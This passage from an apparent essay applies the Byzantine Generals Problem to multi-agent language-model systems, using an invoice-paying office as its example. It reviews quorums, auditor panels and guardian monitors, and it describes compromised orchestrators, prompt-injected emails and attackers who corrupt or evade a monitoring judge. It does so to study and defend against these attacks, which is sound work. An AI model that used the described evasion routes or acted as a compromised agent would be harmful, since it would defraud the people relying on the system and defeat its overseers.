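Computer scientists have studied treacherous commanders for more than forty years. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must satisfy two conditions:

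1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no method works if the messages are unsigned. Suppose the lieutenants are Anna and Boris. The commander tells Anna to attack, but Boris tells her that his order was to retreat. Either Boris is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Anna receives the same messages in both cases. If Boris is lying, the commander is loyal and the second condition requires Anna to attack. Since she can't tell the cases apart, she must attack in both.

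Now suppose the commander did give two orders, telling Boris to retreat and Anna to attack. Anna tells Boris about her order, but by the same reasoning he must always follow the one he received, so he retreats while Anna attacks. Both are loyal, yet they have broken the first condition.

Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often go wrong, and refer readers to the rigorous proof in Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Before that paper, engineers generally assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them.

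The result extends to any number of traitors, m. Suppose a method let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating m generals. If one of the three were a traitor, only m of the simulated generals would be traitors, so the method would work, and the three could copy its result. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. The group needs more than 3m members, which means at least four for one traitor and seven for two.

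Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, and the lieutenants tell one another what order they received. Each then follows the majority, or retreats if there is none. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct copies of the order out of three. If the commander sends three different orders, the lieutenants all have the same three and reach the same decision.

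The number of messages grows quickly with the number of traitors. This method takes 9 messages with four generals, one of them a traitor. The version for more traitors takes 156 with seven generals, two of them traitors, and 3,609 with ten generals, three of them traitors, unless the generals combine some messages.

Signatures make the problem much easier. If nobody can forge the commander's signature, Anna and Boris can show each other their signed orders. Two contradictory orders with the same signature expose the commander, and both lieutenants can retreat. Lamport and colleagues give a method that uses signatures and works for any number of traitors.

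Many later systems use a quorum, a minimum number of members who must approve a decision. With 3m + 1 members, the usual quorum is 2m + 1. Any two quorums then share at least

2(2m + 1) − (3m + 1) = m + 1

members, so at least one of those shared members is honest. If the invoice office had four checkers and required three approvals, an orchestrator couldn't get approval for two different accounts on the same invoice, because an honest checker would have to approve both.

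### What carries over to language models

The invoice office's layout is about the worst possible for this problem. Lamport and colleagues note that two loyal lieutenants can't be guaranteed to agree if every message between them goes through traitors. The ledger agent and the payments agent are in that position until they get a direct link or a shared log. An uncompromised harness that shows every relevant agent the same copy of an order would prevent contradictory orders without voting.

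The generals' default order is also useful. If messages conflict or fail to arrive, the office should not pay.

The first condition does not protect against a traitorous commander who sends everyone the same bad order, because all the loyal lieutenants can obey it and still satisfy both conditions. Agreement ensures that everyone uses the same information, but that information can still be false. Lamport and colleagues make this point about a faulty input device, such as a radar, and recommend several separate devices for important inputs. For bank details, the equivalent would be to check the supplier's signed contract and make a telephone call, since four agents reading the same email would all be relying on one source.

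Voting between processors also relies on the non-faulty ones producing the same output from the same input. Language models may word the same conclusion in many ways, so a vote between them works best on a narrow question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether two account numbers match.

Using copies of one model as checkers is a more serious problem, because every faulty member counts toward the bound and copies can fail together. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 10% chance of fooling any one checker. The table compares independent checkers with copies that always make the same mistake.

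| Checkers | Faulty checkers the group can tolerate | Chance of too many, independent | Chance of too many, identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 2 | 2.6% | 10% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.3% | 10% |

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Using different models should help, but the two verifiers in the EvidenceNet tests were different models and missed the same 24 defects.

Unlike the generals, language models can sometimes judge a message by its content. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had agents score one another's answers, discard some of the lowest-scoring ones and then revise their own. The paper compares this with an earlier method that relied on the confidence each sender claimed. In one test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers that gave wrong answers and claimed complete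 confidence. The honest agents all started with correct answers. After six rounds, their accuracy was 93% when they judged the answers themselves and 10% when they relied on claimed confidence.

Three attackers among seven is more than the generals' bound allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method doesn't guarantee agreement and a mathematician can check an answer without knowing who sent it. The payments agent can't verify a bank account by reasoning alone, so this ability helps it little unless it also has access to an independent record. Lee and colleagues add that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from others and stay wrong.

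### A panel of auditors

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, apply a bound like the generals' to language models that audit other agents. Their defence assumes that an attacker controls fewer than a third of the auditors, and it works in three steps:

1. The software calculates which agents are most central to the flow of messages and audits the top 30%.
2. It draws a few small models at random, called sentries, to examine each audited message. If they all pass it, the message goes through.
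3. If any sentry objects, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote.

In the invoice office, the first step would always select the orchestrator. The software adds up three measures of centrality, and with their usual definitions the orchestrator scores 3 and each subagent about 0.8.

An attacker who wants to avoid the panel needs every sentry to be corrupt. If f of the n auditors are corrupt and the software draws s sentries, the chance of this is roughly (f/n)ˢ. With 30% of auditors corrupt and four sentries, it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. The draw has to be unpredictable, so the orchestrator must not make it. The formula doesn't account for honest sentries that all miss the same attack.

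The main tests used six workers (one malicious), six auditors and three sentries, on questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Across the published results, accuracy averaged 86.4% without an attack, 64.3% under attack and 84.6% with the defence. Wang and colleagues report that the defence recovered 92.5% of the lost accuracy. With six auditors, their bound allows only one to be corrupt, so at least two of the three sentries were always honest. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens near the bound in a larger group.

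Choosing which agents to audit mattered most in layouts with a hub. In a star layout, accuracy on common-sense questions was 85.7% when the software audited agents at random, 90.8% when it audited the most central ones, and 91.1% when it audited all of them. An office with a tight budget should therefore audit the orchestrator first.

### A guardian that reads the messages

Nöther and colleagues tested a simpler defence on BAD-ACTS, a benchmark in which compromised agents try to get others to do harm. They added a guardian agent that reads the other agents' messages and ends the whole run if it detects an attack. The last column below applies the reported fall to the original success rate. That rate counts an attack as successful if any agent could bring it about.

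| Model | Attack success without a guardian | Relative fall with one | Implied success with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b | 81.7% | 55.1% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 62.8% | 22% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 29.9% | 34% |

The guardian helped every model, but more than half of the attacks on GPT-4.1 still worked. It was least useful in debates, where attack success fell by only 10% to 33%. The attacker there often tries to persuade the other agents of a false answer, and a guardian that only reads messages has no separate evidence about who is right. Like DynaTrust's jury, it would probably miss a theft split into ordinary payments.

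When there were no attackers, a model rated the quality of the agents' work 3.67 out of 5 on average with a guardian and 3.56 without one. The difference was not significant, so the guardian probably didn't interrupt honest work very often.

### What the checks cost

MAS-Shield increased running time by 13.9% without an attack and by an average of 25.6% during attacks. Voting on everything added nearly 50% in both cases. For an invoice that takes the agents two minutes, 13.9% is about 17 seconds, which no supplier would notice.

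Peer discussion takes more model calls. With n agents and T rounds, Lee and colleagues' method needs n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents and six rounds make 91 calls, compared with seven if each agent answered once. The extra calls may be justified for a change of bank details, but hardly for a routine $40 stationery bill.

False alarms would cause the office more trouble than delay would. When there was no attack, MAS-Shield's sentries alone flagged about 12% of harmless cases, and the panel reduced this to 2.6%. At forty payments a day, the panel would cut false alarms from nearly five a day to about one.

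A monitor can also become a single point of trust, as the orchestrator was. Wang and colleagues tested a single judge that was itself one of the attackers. The table gives accuracy on common-sense questions, averaged over five layouts.

| Situation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% |
| Attack, no defence | 67.2% |
| Attack, one judge, which the attacker controls | 53.4% |
| Attack, one judge, with a one-in-six chance that the attacker controls it | 83.8% |
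| Attack, MAS-Shield | 89.7% |

A single judge helped on average, but it was worse than having no judge when the attacker targeted it, as a sensible attacker would. The office can limit the damage by letting a monitor stop payments but never order or approve them by itself. A compromised monitor could then halt the office for a day, which would do much less damage than emptying the account. ElBendary's rule of one verifier per contract also limits a corrupt verifier's reach, though a bug in code that all the verifiers share would affect every contract.

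### Replacing, rotating or removing the orchestrator

If the checks find that the orchestrator is compromised, the harness can replace it, with a different model if necessary. But an attacker patient enough to pass every check will keep control of the orchestrator.

Rotating orchestrators doesn't depend on detecting a compromise. Suppose the office takes turns among five orchestrators. Each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, and a compromised one steals €500 every day it is in charge. Over 22 working days, a single orchestrator has a 2% chance of costing the office €11,000, an expected loss of €220. With rotation, each compromised orchestrator can take only about €2,200, but any of the five could be compromised, so the expected loss is still €220 and the chance of losing something rises from 2% to 9.6%. Rotation is therefore worthwhile mainly if each orchestrator's successor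 checks its work, or if a small loss is much easier to bear than a large one.

Starting each invoice with a fresh orchestrator is more useful against prompt injection. ElBendary's design similarly resets every agent's working memory after each run of a process. A hidden instruction in one email could then affect the invoice being processed but not the next, unless it had already reached a shared record. The ledger agent or the harness would have to check for duplicate invoices, as after any replacement of the orchestrator.

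Removing the orchestrator takes away its power to choose steps, withhold reports and describe the day to the manager. A group of equal agents could replace it, but they would need many more messages to reach decisions. Lee and colleagues see problems with earlier designs both with and without leaders. In one with elected leaders, several bad leaders in a row force new elections that use a lot of resources. Another has no leader, but it needs links between all the evaluators and workers, and it works poorly when the evaluators' scores vary widely.

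For the invoice office, a short conventional program would be a better replacement. It could have the mail reader extract the supplier and amount, have the ledger agent check them, compare the account with the protected list, and order the payment. A false invoice could still deceive the agents at each step, as the attacks on systems with a fixed order of agents showed, but no email could make the program skip the account check. The office would then need an orchestrator only for the few invoices that don't fit the pattern, and the finance manager could reasonably read all of those.
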